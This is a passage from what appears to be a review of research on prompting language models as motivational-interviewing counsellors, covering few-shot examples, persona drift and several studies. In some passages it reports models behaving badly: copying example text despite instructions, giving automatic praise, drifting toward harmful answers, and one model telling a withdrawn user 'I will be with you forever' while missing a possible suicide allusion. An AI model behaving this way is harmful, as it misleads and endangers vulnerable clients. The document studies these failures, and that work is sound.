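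The replies can also become monotonous. In the published excerpts, Gemma and Grok open most of their replies with "It sounds like", despite an instruction in the prompt not to repeat themselves. The models could not detect the repetition because their input did not include their own earlier replies.

In *PAIR-SAFE*, Kim, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) gave the counsellor model a short list of MI principles and had a second model check each reply against the MITI and request a revision if it fell short. With GPT-6 Sol as the counsellor, the ratio of reflections to questions rose from 1.2 to 5.6, partly because the number of questions halved. The score for cultivating change talk hardly changed (4.0 to 4.1), and it fell with three of the four other counsellor models.

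A clinician on the team compared 48 replies before and after revision. Thirty clearly improved, often because they became less directive, but ten were worse in some way. In some cases, a supportive statement replaced an open question, giving the client fewer chances to voice their own reasons for change. If a smoker says, "My daughter asked me why I smoke," a warm reflection may be welcome, but "What did you tell her?" could bring out more change talk.

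Good human counsellors reflect far less than this. The model that checked the replies also scored 155 good human sessions, which averaged 54% complex reflections and an R:Q of 0.88, one-sixth of the R:Q it gave the revised chatbot. AutoMISC had given the same human sessions an R:Q of 2.3, so ratios from different coders are not comparable.

The MITI's thresholds are minimums and give no reason to think that 96% complex reflections is better than 60%. A very high percentage shows that the model can produce complex reflections, but not that its guesses are right or help the client talk about change. Huang and colleagues' warning about simple reflections also applies here, and Dr. Anderson's expert testers complained that constant complex reflections can make a client feel unheard. A developer who wants a more natural mix could tell the model when a plain restatement, or even "Okay", is enough.

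## Few-shot examples of counselling

A developer who wants a more natural mix of reflections can also give the model few-shot examples that pair a client's remark with a good counsellor's reply. The model then follows the pattern when responding to the real client. Researchers call this in-context learning, although the model's weights stay the same.

### How examples influence a reply

Examples act through attention, the mechanism a language model uses to draw on earlier text as it writes. For each piece of text in the prompt, the model computes a key, which works like a label, and a value, which holds what that piece can contribute. Both are lists of numbers. For the word it is about to write, the model computes a third list, the query, and compares it with every key. The better the match, the larger the weight *w* on that piece's value *v*:

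contribution of the earlier text = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

The model repeats this calculation many times for every word. Suppose one sample client says that a glass of wine is the only way to unwind. When the smoker says that a cigarette is the only break of the day, the wine passage will probably match well, so the sample reply to it influences the model's response more than a sample reply about vegetables does.

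The weights add up to 1, so more weight on one example leaves less for the other examples and the instructions. *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting* (2026) gives this as a likely reason the benefit of extra examples levels off. Once a few examples have made the pattern clear, the rest mostly repeat it, and in a very long prompt they may take weight away from something useful.

Examples convey things that are awkward to state as rules. "Keep your responses short" leaves the model to decide what counts as short, whereas a two-sentence sample reply shows the intended length. The same reply also shows how closely to follow the client's wording and that the reflection comes before the question.

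Models copy the form of examples more easily than the substance, though. *LittleLearner* (2026) describes a small model that adjusted the length of its answers to match sample solutions to arithmetic problems, but most of the sample formats made its answers worse. A counselling model could likewise learn to write one reflection and one question without learning what to reflect.

### Building one example

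CounselLLM's examples come from real clients and are confidential, so an invented one has to serve here. A developer might build it like this:

1. Pick a remark that contains both sides of the ambivalence: "I know I should cook, but I get home with nothing left in me, so it's takeaway again most nights."
2. Decide what the reply should achieve. This client is in contemplation, so it is too early for a plan. The reply should help them say why cooking matters to them.
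3. Write a reflection that covers both sides and puts the change talk second.
4. Add one open question and stop.
5. Label each part, to check that it does what the framework asks for.

| Part of the reply | Wording | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection | "You're worn out by evening, and you'd still like to be someone who cooks." | Complex, double-sided, ends on change talk |
| Question | "What would that be like?" | Open; invites the client to picture life without the habit |

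The reply has 19 words, one fewer than the remark. The developer can leave the labels in the prompt, which ties the example to the terms in the framework, but the model may then print labels in its own replies. The developer can instead use the labels only to check that the whole set of examples has the intended mix.

A model can also copy the faults in its examples. Bak and colleagues print a sample reply to a client who eats sugary cereal because mornings are rushed. It reflects the client's motivation, praises their self-awareness, and asks what "small step" they could take. That last part is a planning question, which comes too early in a first reply to someone who is still undecided. A model that imitated it would also plan too early, a habit that five lines of MIBot's prompt address. The reply also opens with "It sounds like", a phrase that MIBot's developers banned.

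### CounselLLM's first study

Bak and colleagues measured what examples add to an MI prompt before they tried CounselLLM on real users. They started with transcripts of roughly ten-minute MI sessions that 52 people had attended for an earlier project. They compiled 20 segments from 20 of the transcripts, each with at least one exchange between a counsellor and a client in the contemplation stage. Trained counsellors reviewed the segments.

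They chose segments that showed self-reevaluation, the process in the TTM by which people compare a habit with the kind of person they want to be. Bak and colleagues divide it into four subprocesses. A reply can appeal to thought (cognitive) or feeling (affective), and it can have clients consider themselves with the unhealthy habit or without it. The set covered all four equally. For the client who lives on takeaways, they would look like this:

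| Subprocess | What the reply leads the client to consider |
|---|---|
| Cognitive reassessment, with the habit | The long-term risks of takeaways conflict with the healthy life they value |
| Cognitive reassessment, without the habit | Home cooking would give them more energy and suits their idea of themselves as health-conscious |
| Affective reassessment, with the habit | Another takeaway leaves them disappointed in themselves |
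| Affective reassessment, without the habit | Eating well would give them a sense of accomplishment |

The researchers then built five versions of the system on Llama 3 8B, each adding something to the one before. They wrote 27 client messages, combining three dietary concerns (sugar and salt, unhealthy fats, too few fruits and vegetables) with three barriers (no routine, no time, poor access or high cost) and wording each combination in three ways. Each version answered each message once, with no earlier conversation. Two researchers coded the replies independently and settled their disagreements by discussion. The table shows how often each subprocess occurred per reply:

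| Version | Cognitive, without the habit | Cognitive, with the habit | Affective, without the habit | Affective, with the habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 with no additions | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |
| Persona | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |
| + knowledge of MI and diet | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |
| + knowledge of the TTM | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| + examples | 1.52 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.19 |

The persona alone lowered the most common subprocess from 0.52 to 0.22. All the theory raised it only to 0.37, while the examples raised it to 1.52, about four times that level.

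The initial drop may not mean the persona made the counselling worse, because the definitions count information that leads clients to reassess themselves, and Llama 3 gives a lot of information without a persona. A short lecture on the benefits of vegetables could earn a code that a good reflection would not.

The full version significantly outperformed all the others on the two subprocesses without the habit, but only the first three on the two with it, so the last step's rise from 0.30 to 0.52 could be due to chance. The affective figures are small in any case, since 0.22 amounts to six instances in 27 replies.

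### The comparison with two counsellors

Two counsellors, each with more than three years of experience in MI and dietary counselling, wrote replies to the 27 messages. The full version of CounselLLM did not differ significantly from them in its use of open questions, reflections or summaries, or in its vocabulary range and reading level, but its wording was more concrete. Of the replies by the model and both counsellors, 94% began with a reflection and 90% ended with an open question.

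Good examples would produce this order, but they may not be the cause here. Bak and colleagues coded MI skills only for the full version, so Llama 3 might have followed the same order with the persona alone.

CounselLLM affirmed clients significantly more often than the counsellors did. Bak and colleagues suggest this is because developers design AI systems to be supportive. It could also come from the persona or the examples, and the study's design doesn't separate these explanations. One extra affirmation in a single reply is harmless, but over a dozen turns a client may start to find the praise automatic.

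The model also referred to the unhealthy habit far more than the counsellors did, who mostly talked about life without it. Bak and colleagues consider this a strength, because seeing a conflict between a habit and one's values can motivate change. They had also told the persona to raise negative consequences, to offset language models' tendency to agree with people. In MI, it matters whether the client or the counsellor names these consequences, but the subprocess codes do not distinguish a reply that asks about them from one that lists them.

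### Whether the examples caused the jump

Bak and colleagues conclude that the five versions clarified what the persona, the knowledge and the examples each contributed, but their conclusion about the examples needs qualifying.

The researchers picked the segments because they showed the four subprocesses, then counted those subprocesses in the replies. The jump therefore shows that Llama 3 imitates the examples, but not that its replies became better MI. If the segments had been full of simple reflections, the model would presumably have produced more of those.

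The test messages also resembled the examples. The researchers deliberately included segments about lack of routine, lack of time, and poor access or high cost, the three barriers in the 27 test messages. The study therefore can't show how the model would respond to a client with a different barrier, such as a partner who does all the cooking.

No version of the prompt had only the examples. The definitions may have helped the model recognise what the examples had in common, in which case the examples would help less without them. Or the examples may be enough, and the pages of theory unnecessary. A sixth version with only the examples would show which is true. A seventh, with good MI replies chosen without regard to the subprocesses, would show whether the choice of segments mattered or whether any real counselling would have helped. It would also be useful to know how long the replies were,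 because longer ones have room for more subprocesses.

The comparison is still informative because describing several kinds of theory in the prompt barely changed the main figure, while including examples of the same theory in use changed it a great deal.

### Turning examples into written strategies

An earlier project took the opposite route and converted examples into rules. Xie, Majumder and colleagues (2024), in *Few-shot Dialogue Strategy Learning for Motivational Interviewing via Inductive Reasoning*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 study five dialogues by expert counsellors and write down what the experts were doing. The system, called DIIR, works through the dialogues one counsellor turn at a time:

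1. One copy of the model reads the conversation so far and writes a reply.
2. A second copy compares this with what the expert said.
3. If the two differ too much, a third copy writes a strategy that should bring the reply closer, and the first copy tries again. This can happen up to three times.
4. The system stores the strategy with a description of the situation it suits.

In one dialogue, a client who had stopped smoking said they still craved it. In its first attempt, the model called cravings normal and offered to discuss ways of managing them. The expert had said, "It's something that's always on your mind." The system then wrote a strategy for clients who admit that resisting is hard, which was to acknowledge the struggle in one reflective sentence and not jump to solutions. With that instruction, the model replied that it sounded really tough to resist the cravings.

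In a new conversation, the system describes the client's situation, finds the ten most similar stored situations, picks the most suitable strategy and follows it. Xie and colleagues compared this method with ordinary few-shot prompts at counsellor turns in good demonstration sessions from the AnnoMI collection. "Active listening" in the table is the share of the counsellor's behaviours that were questions or reflections.

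| Prompt | GPT-3.5, active listening | GPT-3.5, complex reflections per simple one | GPT-4, active listening | GPT-4, complex reflections per simple one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 43% | 44.8 | 41% | 11.8 |
| Five random examples | 52% | 7.1 | 45% | 10.6 |
| Five most similar examples | 54% | 4.3 | 46% | 4.2 |
| All the example dialogues | 28% | 6.3 | 38% | 10.8 |
| Written strategies | 61% | 115 | 60% | 135 |
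| Human counsellors | 59% | 2.3 | 59% | 2.3 |

The strategies produced the most active listening and the fewest violations of MI (1.3% of behaviours with GPT-3.5 and 0.6% with GPT-4). They also produced the highest ratio of complex to simple reflections, which Xie and colleagues consider better. But using one simple reflection for every 115 complex ones is very different from how the experts speak in the dialogues. The similar examples brought both models much closer to the human mix.

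The effect is even clearer in Mistral 7B, a weaker open model that could not follow its own written strategies consistently. With examples, it went from 22.5 complex reflections per simple one to about 2, and its ratio of reflections to questions (R:Q) rose from 1.15 to about 1.6, close to the human counsellors' 1.5. Examples seem to be good at conveying proportions, which a rule such as "use reflective statements" doesn't specify. The figures are rough, because an automatic classifier did the coding and the ratio of complex to simple reflections swings widely when simple ones are rare.

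Xie and colleagues describe their R:Q of about 1.0 as good according to MI guidelines, but in the current MITI it is only "fair".

They also asked crowd workers which reply sounded less like an expert and more like an interested companion. With GPT-3.5, the workers preferred replies prompted with the strategies to those prompted with any of the three kinds of example. With GPT-4, the workers clearly preferred the strategies only over random examples. They slightly preferred similar examples to the strategies, but the difference was not significant.

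A strategy drawn from a single moment can generalise badly. In one case, a client had just heard about the health risks of drinking and said, "Well, that's not good news." The system retrieved a strategy for hesitant clients and told the client that it was important to consider the risks and benefits of their drinking. Simply reflecting the client's dismay would have been better MI.

### GPT-4 reflections without examples

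Brown, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Generation, Distillation and Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing-Style Reflections*, found that GPT-4 could write single reflections without examples. They used one prompt for simple reflections and another for complex ones, and added a sentence requiring a statement after some early attempts came out as questions. Raters with basic MI training reviewed 61 reflections of each kind, and a majority judged every one consistent with MI. Of the reflections meant to be complex, 87% were complex.

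The same paper cites an earlier test in which GPT-3, prompted with examples, wrote acceptable reflections 89% of the time. Both the model and the prompt changed between the two tests, so the improvement isn't evidence that examples help or hurt. It does show that a strong model can produce a named type of utterance from a description alone.

In *Generation of Backward-Looking Complex Reflections for a Motivational Interviewing–Based Smoking Cessation Chatbot*, Kumar, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the harder task of writing backward-looking reflections, again without examples. These reflections connect the client's latest answer to something they said earlier. If a smoker dislikes having bad breath and later says they want to cut down, the counsellor might suggest that cutting down could help with the breath. The prompt defined complex reflections and prohibited questions, unrequested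 advice and disagreement. It also required each reflection to refer to the latest answer, bring in exactly one earlier detail, infer something about the client, and avoid summarising the conversation.

Three raters judged 150 of these reflections, based on the transcripts of 50 smokers, and accepted 88% on average. They agreed on individual reflections only slightly more than chance would predict (kappa between 0.16 and 0.36), partly because they accepted nearly all of them. The criteria were mostly about form. Even a clumsy inference passed if it was based on the smoker's latest answer and an earlier one.

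In both projects, the researchers decided in advance that the next utterance would be a reflection and what kind it would be. A model running a whole session has to choose between a simple reflection, a complex one, a question and a brief "okay". Complex reflections are no longer scarce. When Jha and colleagues tested newer models on clinical sessions, nearly all the reflections were complex. Examples might now be more useful for showing a model when to give a plainer response.

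### How many examples, and which ones

Nobody has published a test that varies the number of examples in an MI prompt in small steps. In the closest test, by Xie and colleagues, five examples raised GPT-3.5's active listening by about ten percentage points, but including all the example dialogues lowered it to well below its level with no examples.

Results on other tasks are mostly similar. In *The Few-shot Dilemma*, Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025) had seven models sort software requirements into categories, with up to 160 examples. Four of them, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, did best with roughly 5 to 20 examples and then slowly declined. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, got worse from the start, while Mistral 7B kept improving.

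Imitating a writer's style is closer to counselling, because it also depends on tone and rhythm. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) asked models to imitate ordinary people's style from writing samples. Five samples worked better than none, but going from two to ten made little difference. *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested up to 20 excerpts on a similar task and reports the best results with five. A developer could reasonably start with about five MI examples and add more only if doing so improves the transcripts. CounselLLM's 20 examples may have been more than it needed, though they had to cover four subprocesses and several barriers.

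A large stock of examples may be better used for training. In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025), three examples in the prompt worked as well as training on 5,000. Further training examples kept improving the results, while adding more examples to the prompt eventually made them worse. Another option is to condense the examples into written advice, as DIIR does, but this does not always help. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) found that on mathematics and science questions, such a summary beat a prompt with hundreds of examples but did not beat a prompt with a few.

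The evidence on choosing examples is more divided. One approach is to search a collection for the examples most similar to the client's latest message. Tang and colleagues found that choosing examples with similar words worked best for almost all their models. But Wang and colleagues found that similar examples worked worse for imitating a person's writing style. When the model was given random samples of a person's emails, a program trained to recognise authors ranked the right person among its top five guesses 69% of the time. This fell to 36% when the samples covered the same topic as the email to be written. They suggest that samples on a single topic show too little of a person's range.

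Similar examples can also distract the model. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) reports that, in some settings, replacing random examples with retrieved ones cut accuracy on reasoning problems from 68% to 27%, partly because the retrieved examples were long and partly because they drew the model's attention away from the problem.

For MI, Xie and colleagues found that similar examples balanced complex and simple reflections better than random ones, but barely increased active listening. The safest choice is probably a small set that varies in topic and in the counsellor's response. For instance, the few-shot baseline in *Schema-Guided Response Generation using Multi-Frame Dialogue State for Motivational Interviewing Systems* (2025) had examples of questions, affirmations, reflections and summaries. The set should also include a client who is ready to plan and one who isn't, or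 the model may respond to both the same way. Order also matters a little. In *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting*, shuffling the examples changed accuracy on a classification task by two to three percentage points.

### Copied words and borrowed facts

A model may reuse the wording of an example along with its pattern. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) gave six models three product reviews by one person and asked for a new review of something else in the same style. They did this with two sets of reviews for each of 100 people, then counted the sentences that matched the originals exactly. Gemini 3 Pro copied 743 sentences, Claude Opus 4.5 copied 11, and GPT 5.2 copied 2. For comparison, the reviewers themselves repeated 58 sentences from one set to the other.

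Gemini 3 Pro still copied 690 sentences when a second prompt firmly told the models not to copy. It had ranked first for imitating style largely because it reused the originals. A developer who judged an MI prompt by how closely the replies resembled expert counselling could likewise give high scores to replies that copy the examples.

Copying from the examples is probably less common in counselling, where nobody asks the model to impersonate a particular writer, and newer models may behave differently. But it would do more harm there. Although a stock phrase such as "part of you wants to quit" can suit many clients, a reflection depends on facts about one person. If a sample client worries about a daughter's asthma and the model mentions a daughter to a smoker who has no children, the smoker will know that the reply isn't based on what they said.

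Real transcripts add a privacy risk. Bak and colleagues keep their segments confidential to protect the people in them, but a system with those segments in its prompt could repeat parts of them to a stranger. Developers can reduce both risks by inventing the clients or changing their details, and by checking the model's replies for long passages that match the examples.

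## How well the prompt holds over a conversation

A prompt that produces a good first reply may work less well by the fifteenth. Many of the tests described so far could not detect this, because the model wrote only one reply or, as in the NIMHANS benchmark, wrote each reply without access to its earlier ones.

Late in a conversation with the smoker whose cigarette is the only break of the day, three failures are possible:

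| Failure | What the counsellor does | What the MITI and MISC ratios would show |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the role | Lists nicotine products unasked, or agrees that there is no need to quit | Unrequested advice lowers the MI-consistent percentage, but agreeing may not |
| Repeating one technique | Praises the smoker's honesty in every reply | Very little, since affirmations count as MI-consistent |
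| Omitting a step | Reflects on stress at work for twenty turns and never asks why the smoker wants to quit | Nothing, since the ratios only count what happened |

A model acting as a counsellor can stay in role throughout a long conversation and still repeat itself or skip a step. Most research on long conversations is instead about persona drift, where the model gradually moves away from its assigned role or instructions.

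### Attention decay

*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known explanation of drift. When copies of Llama 2 70B talked to each other, they drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds. Li and colleagues attributed this to attention decay. Attention weights add up to 1, so each new message can reduce the system prompt's share.

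Suppose a counselling prompt is 600 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). Early in the conversation, when the model's input totals 1,000 tokens, the prompt makes up 60% of it, but this falls to 6% once the total reaches 10,000. If the model spread its attention evenly across the input, the instructions' share of attention would also fall tenfold. Real models do not spread it evenly, so the example shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

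The remedy that Li and colleagues proposed, split-softmax, forces the model to pay more attention to the prompt. If π is the prompt's current share of attention, the method changes it as follows:

new share = πᵏ, with k between 0 and 1

It then scales down the attention on everything else so that the total is still 1. With k at 0.5, a share of 6% becomes 24%, while a share of 60% becomes only 77%, so the prompt's share grows proportionally more when it is small. Setting k to 1 changes nothing, and setting it to 0 would leave no attention for what the client says. The method needs no retraining, but it does need access to the model's internal calculations, which developers who rent a commercial model don't have.

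Newer models still fail to follow some instructions over a long conversation. *One Battle After Another* (2026) tested how well models follow 12 groups of constraints, none of them about counselling, over many turns. The gaps between models widened as the conversations got longer. GPT-5, which is no longer OpenAI's newest model, did best, with a stability score of 66%.

### What replaces the instructions

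Attention decay explains why a model follows its instructions less closely as a conversation goes on, but it doesn't predict what the model will do instead. Ko and Geiping (2026) studied this in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* by having models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. When two copies of the same model debated, their replies gradually settled into a style typical of that model, whatever the topic. This also happened when neither copy had a side to defend.

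Different models also influenced each other's behaviour, though unequally. Claude Haiku changed little, and its partners picked up some of its habits, such as commenting on the discussion itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. If counselling works in a similar way, a model would drift as the MI prompt's influence fades, partly towards its own usual manner, including its readiness to solve problems, and partly towards the client's. It is very uncertain whether counselling does work this way, since these were arguments between models.

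One form of this pull is echoing, in which a speaker gradually adopts its partner's language and opinions. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, found that the format of the stored conversation affects echoing. They simulated conversations between a client and a responder, using either an ordinary transcript or one that labelled each line "self" or "partner" from the point of view of the model reading it. They asked the model playing the client the same questions about its concerns, emotions and motivations before and during each conversation. Its answers shifted less with the relabelled transcript, and human checkers no longer found any echoing.

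In tests with simulated clients, a client that echoes an encouraging counsellor will produce change talk, so a failure of the simulation can look like successful counselling. This risk grows with the length of the conversation, and a test of persona drift has to vary that length.

### The Assistant Axis

A study from January 2026 looked for drift in a model's internal state instead of in its words. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, worked with three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, in four steps:

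1. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in each.
2. While the model answered, they recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it writes, and averaged them for each role.
3. They did the same for the model's default persona, the helpful AI assistant that its developers trained it to be.
4. They subtracted the average of all the roles from the default. The result is a direction in the space of activations, which they call the Assistant Axis.

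A reply's position on this axis indicates how closely the model is acting as its usual assistant. The researchers had other models play users in four kinds of conversation, with 100 conversations of each kind and up to 15 turns in each. The models stayed close to their usual assistant when the user wanted help with coding or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. This happened with all three models, whichever of three other models played the user.

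The movement was less steady than the word "drift" implies. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. Requests for practical instructions kept the model near the assistant, while disclosures of emotional vulnerability moved it away. The conversation's length may still matter indirectly, because the latest message depends on what was said before it.

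This result is awkward for MI because a good counsellor invites clients to talk about what troubles them and holds back practical instructions, which would create the conditions in which these models moved furthest.

Moving away from the assistant persona makes harm more likely, although many other personas are harmless. In a separate test, models that had moved further away while playing a role tended to be more likely to answer a harmful question on the next turn (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). In one long conversation, a simulated user confided a trauma and withdrew from other people. Qwen told the user "I will be with you forever" and missed a possible allusion to suicide. In MI terms, this is an extreme case of capitulation, because Qwen was very warm but gave no direction.

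Lu and colleagues prevented such replies with activation capping, which sets a minimum position on the axis:

new activation = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the Assistant Axis, h·v is the position on the axis and τ is the minimum. If the position is above τ, the formula changes nothing. For example, with a v of length 1, a position of 3 and a minimum of 5, the formula moves the activation 2 units back towards the assistant. On prompts written to draw models into harmful personas, capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. When the researchers replayed the conversation with the withdrawn user, the capped model still offered support but suggested contact with other people.

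The models in these conversations had no system prompt, so the study measured drift from the default assistant persona, not from a counsellor persona. An MI prompt might reduce drift or change the persona the model starts from. Capping could also make a model worse at MI, because it restores the default assistant persona, which tends to give advice. The study also used simulated users, and none of its three models was a frontier model or trained to reason before answering.

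### CounselLLM over whole conversations

After comparing versions of their prompt on single replies, Bak and colleagues tested the full version of CounselLLM in live conversations. They recruited 26 people and describe a sample of 24. In this crossover study, each person talked to both CounselLLM and a baseline, which was the same Llama 3 8B model with a plain instruction prompt. Each conversation lasted up to about ten minutes and covered a different dietary concern, and the researchers varied which system came first.

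Conversations averaged 11.7 turns with CounselLLM and 10.1 with the baseline. These figures appear to count both speakers, based on the number of client statements the researchers coded, so a typical session with CounselLLM had about six exchanges.

Because CounselLLM keeps only the latest five or six turns, the scaffold never shrank to a small share of the text, so attention decay was unlikely. Six exchanges with a constantly refreshed prompt are little evidence of how CounselLLM would perform in an hour-long session that kept the full history.

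The researchers divided each conversation into three equal phases and coded both speakers. The table shows totals across all the participants:

| | Early | Middle | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmations by CounselLLM | 34 | 40 | 50 |
| Affirmations by the baseline | 3 | 8 | 12 |
| Open questions by the baseline | 4 | 11 | 10 |
| Sustain talk from clients of the baseline | 11 | 19 | 20 |

CounselLLM asked 38 open questions in the early phase. Its reflections rose from 21 in the middle phase to 25 in the final one. Its clients' change talk rose from 11 statements in the early phase to 24 in the middle phase. Their commitments rose from 4 in the middle phase to 19 in the final one, and their sustain talk fell from 4 statements early on to none at the end.

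Before and after each conversation, participants rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to change their diet immediately. Ratings rose with both systems, but significantly more with CounselLLM. The difference between the two accounted for roughly 6% of the variation in the ratings. Participants' knowledge of healthy eating did not change significantly, nor did their views of its benefits and barriers or of the risks of a poor diet. Bak and colleagues expected this, because people in the contemplation stage already know why they should change.

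The researchers acknowledge that participants may have known the study was about behaviour change, which could have influenced their answers. They also collected the ratings right after each conversation and did not measure what anyone ate later.

Participants wrote longer messages to CounselLLM than to the baseline (24 words on average, against 20) and used more words such as "I" and "my" (1.95 per message, against 1.52). Bak and colleagues interpret both as signs of greater self-disclosure. But these words made up about 8% of the text with both systems, so participants used more of them because they wrote more. The participants' comments are better evidence of a difference. One complained that the baseline wrote too many long paragraphs and asked too few follow-up questions, while another said that talking to CounselLLM felt "warm and natural".

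### Adaptation or repetition

CounselLLM's affirmations rose by nearly half over the conversation, from about 0.7 per reply to slightly more than one, with roughly 47 replies in each phase. The scaffold encourages affirmation, and its effect in this respect had not faded and, if anything, had grown stronger.

Bak and colleagues see this as part of a successful sequence, in which affirmations and reflections increased as clients moved towards commitment. A good human counsellor might show the same pattern, since a client who has just promised to cook on Sundays has given them something to affirm.

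The model may also have been copying its own earlier replies. The latest ones were always in the prompt, where they probably worked much like few-shot examples. If they all praised the client, the next reply would likely do so too, whatever the client had said.

The baseline's affirmations quadrupled over the conversation, even though it had no MI scaffold and its clients were not moving towards change (their sustain talk nearly doubled). The numbers are small, but they suggest that Llama 3 affirms people more as a conversation goes on, whether or not they make progress. Some of CounselLLM's increase in affirmations may have the same cause.

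The totals are not enough to answer the question, because affirmations and commitments rose together and either could have encouraged the other. Someone reading the transcripts could learn more by checking whether each affirmation refers to something the client has just said or done, and whether the praise decreases when a client backs away from changing.

### Steps that never happened

ARC, a voice assistant for older adults that runs on a speech version of GPT-4o, provides much more data on complete sessions. For *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants*, Viranda, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 80 people aged 65 to 80 talk to ARC on a tablet. The participants completed 473 sessions, which averaged 19 turns and six minutes.

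ARC had six types of session. Two were check-ins, in which it asked about mood or memory and was supposed to offer no help. The others trained memory strategies, explored the person's past, or worked on physical or social well-being. The physical and social sessions combined MI with behavioural activation, a therapy that helps people plan meaningful activities.

The prompt for each session listed its required steps. The researchers measured how much of the planned structure ARC delivered, and how many of the components that the underlying therapies require, such as drawing out motivation or making a plan. They also counted drift, meaning turns in which ARC departed from the protocol. The figures cover 449 sessions:

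| Session | Structure delivered | Therapeutic components delivered | Turns marked as drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and thinking check-in | 95% | 92% | 12% |
| Mental health check-in | 94% | 91% | 8% |
| Exploring the past | 89% | 86% | 2% |
| Memory and thinking skills | 68% | 80% | 11% |
| Social wellness | 73% | 59% | 5% |
| Physical wellness | 70% | 54% | 24% |

The two sessions based entirely on MI and behavioural activation did worst on therapeutic components, leaving out more than 40% of them. The conversations could still be coherent, which makes missing steps hard to notice, and participants generally rated ARC as useful.

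Some of these omissions may have been good MI. If someone isn't ready to exercise more, a counsellor should not push for a plan in a six-minute conversation, but leaving it out still lowers the coverage score. Viranda and colleagues measured whether ARC delivered each component, not how well it was delivered or whether the timing was right.

### When drift occurred

In five of the six session types, drift was rare at the start and most common later on. In physical wellness, ARC drifted in 3% of turns in the first tenth of the session. The rate reached 38% (95% interval 25% to 50%) between 60% and 70% of the way through. Drift peaked somewhat later in both check-ins and the memory skills session, at 20% to 30%. It never exceeded 11% in the social session or 6% in the session on the past.

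This pattern is consistent with instructions losing their effect over time, but the work also changes later in a session. Planning tends to come towards the end, when a model is most likely to tell people what to do. In the check-ins, most episodes of drift involved an action that the protocol ruled out for that session. The check-ins banned coping advice and goal-setting, so the model may well have been reverting to its usual problem-solving.

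The drift figures are probably too low. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, coded the sessions, and the researchers compared its labels with human ones for 12 of them. Human coders marked 30 turns as drift, while the model marked 15 of those and no others. If it missed half of the drift across all sessions, the overall rate would be about 21% instead of the reported 10.5%. Its coverage scores matched the human ones much better (agreement of 0.82 for structure and 0.74 for therapeutic components, where 1 is perfect).

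Viranda and colleagues conclude that ARC's main weakness was incomplete delivery, not drift. This is well supported for social wellness, where ARC left out 41% of the therapeutic components and even doubling the drift rate would put only about 10% of turns off protocol. It is less clear for physical wellness, where doubling the drift rate would put nearly half of the turns off protocol. The two measures also have different units, since omissions are counted in components and drift in turns.

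### From one session to the next

Few tests follow the same client through several sessions, although real counselling often takes more than one. ARC comes closest, with up to six sessions per person over three days. After each session, a model wrote a summary that included the person's goals and any action they had agreed to. The program added the relevant summaries to later prompts, along with a profile based on questionnaires.

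Starting each session with a fresh prompt and a short summary of earlier sessions keeps days of conversation from accumulating after the instructions, but the model has no access to anything the summary leaves out.

ARC made little visible use of this information. The researchers measured how similar its replies were to the participants' background texts by converting both into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. ARC's replies matched the topic of the session well, but they were only slightly more similar to the participant's own background than to other people's (an average similarity of 0.297, which was 0.007 higher). Participants still felt that ARC tailored its conversations to their health, abilities and preferences, with average ratings between 3.8 and 4.0 out of 5.

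The similarity score is coarse, so one well-chosen reference to an earlier session would barely change it. But the gap between the score and the ratings suggests that clients can feel known by a system that mostly talks about the right subject. Each person did each type of session only once, so the study did not test whether ARC would become repetitive if someone had the same type every week.

### Reminding the model of its role

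The simplest remedy for drift is to repeat the instructions during the conversation, which researchers call reinjection. In the earlier example, repeating the 600-token prompt at 10,000 tokens would raise its share only from 6% to 11%, but would put the instructions right before the model's next reply.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a persona prompt holds over a conversation, using GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B in September 2026. The models played students with ADHD who were telling a friend about their school day. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 28 turns, 14 of them by the student. After every four turns, four judge models rated the student's ADHD symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54.

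Without any help, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6, so the students had largely lost the trait that defined them. The researchers compared this with three kinds of intervention:

- **A reminder** of two sentences told the model to remember the persona in its system prompt and let it show naturally.
- **Reinjection** repeated the full persona.
- **A behaviour-specific instruction** told the model what to correct. A separate model compared the latest ratings on 18 symptoms with the first ones, read the last four messages, and wrote two to four sentences for the situation.

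The program inserted the reminder and the full persona either three times on a fixed schedule or whenever the rating had moved far enough from its starting point. It removed each message after one reply.

| Intervention | First rating | Last rating | Reduction in the later rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Reminder, when drift appeared | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
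| Full persona, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona, when drift appeared | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Behaviour-specific instruction, when drift appeared | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

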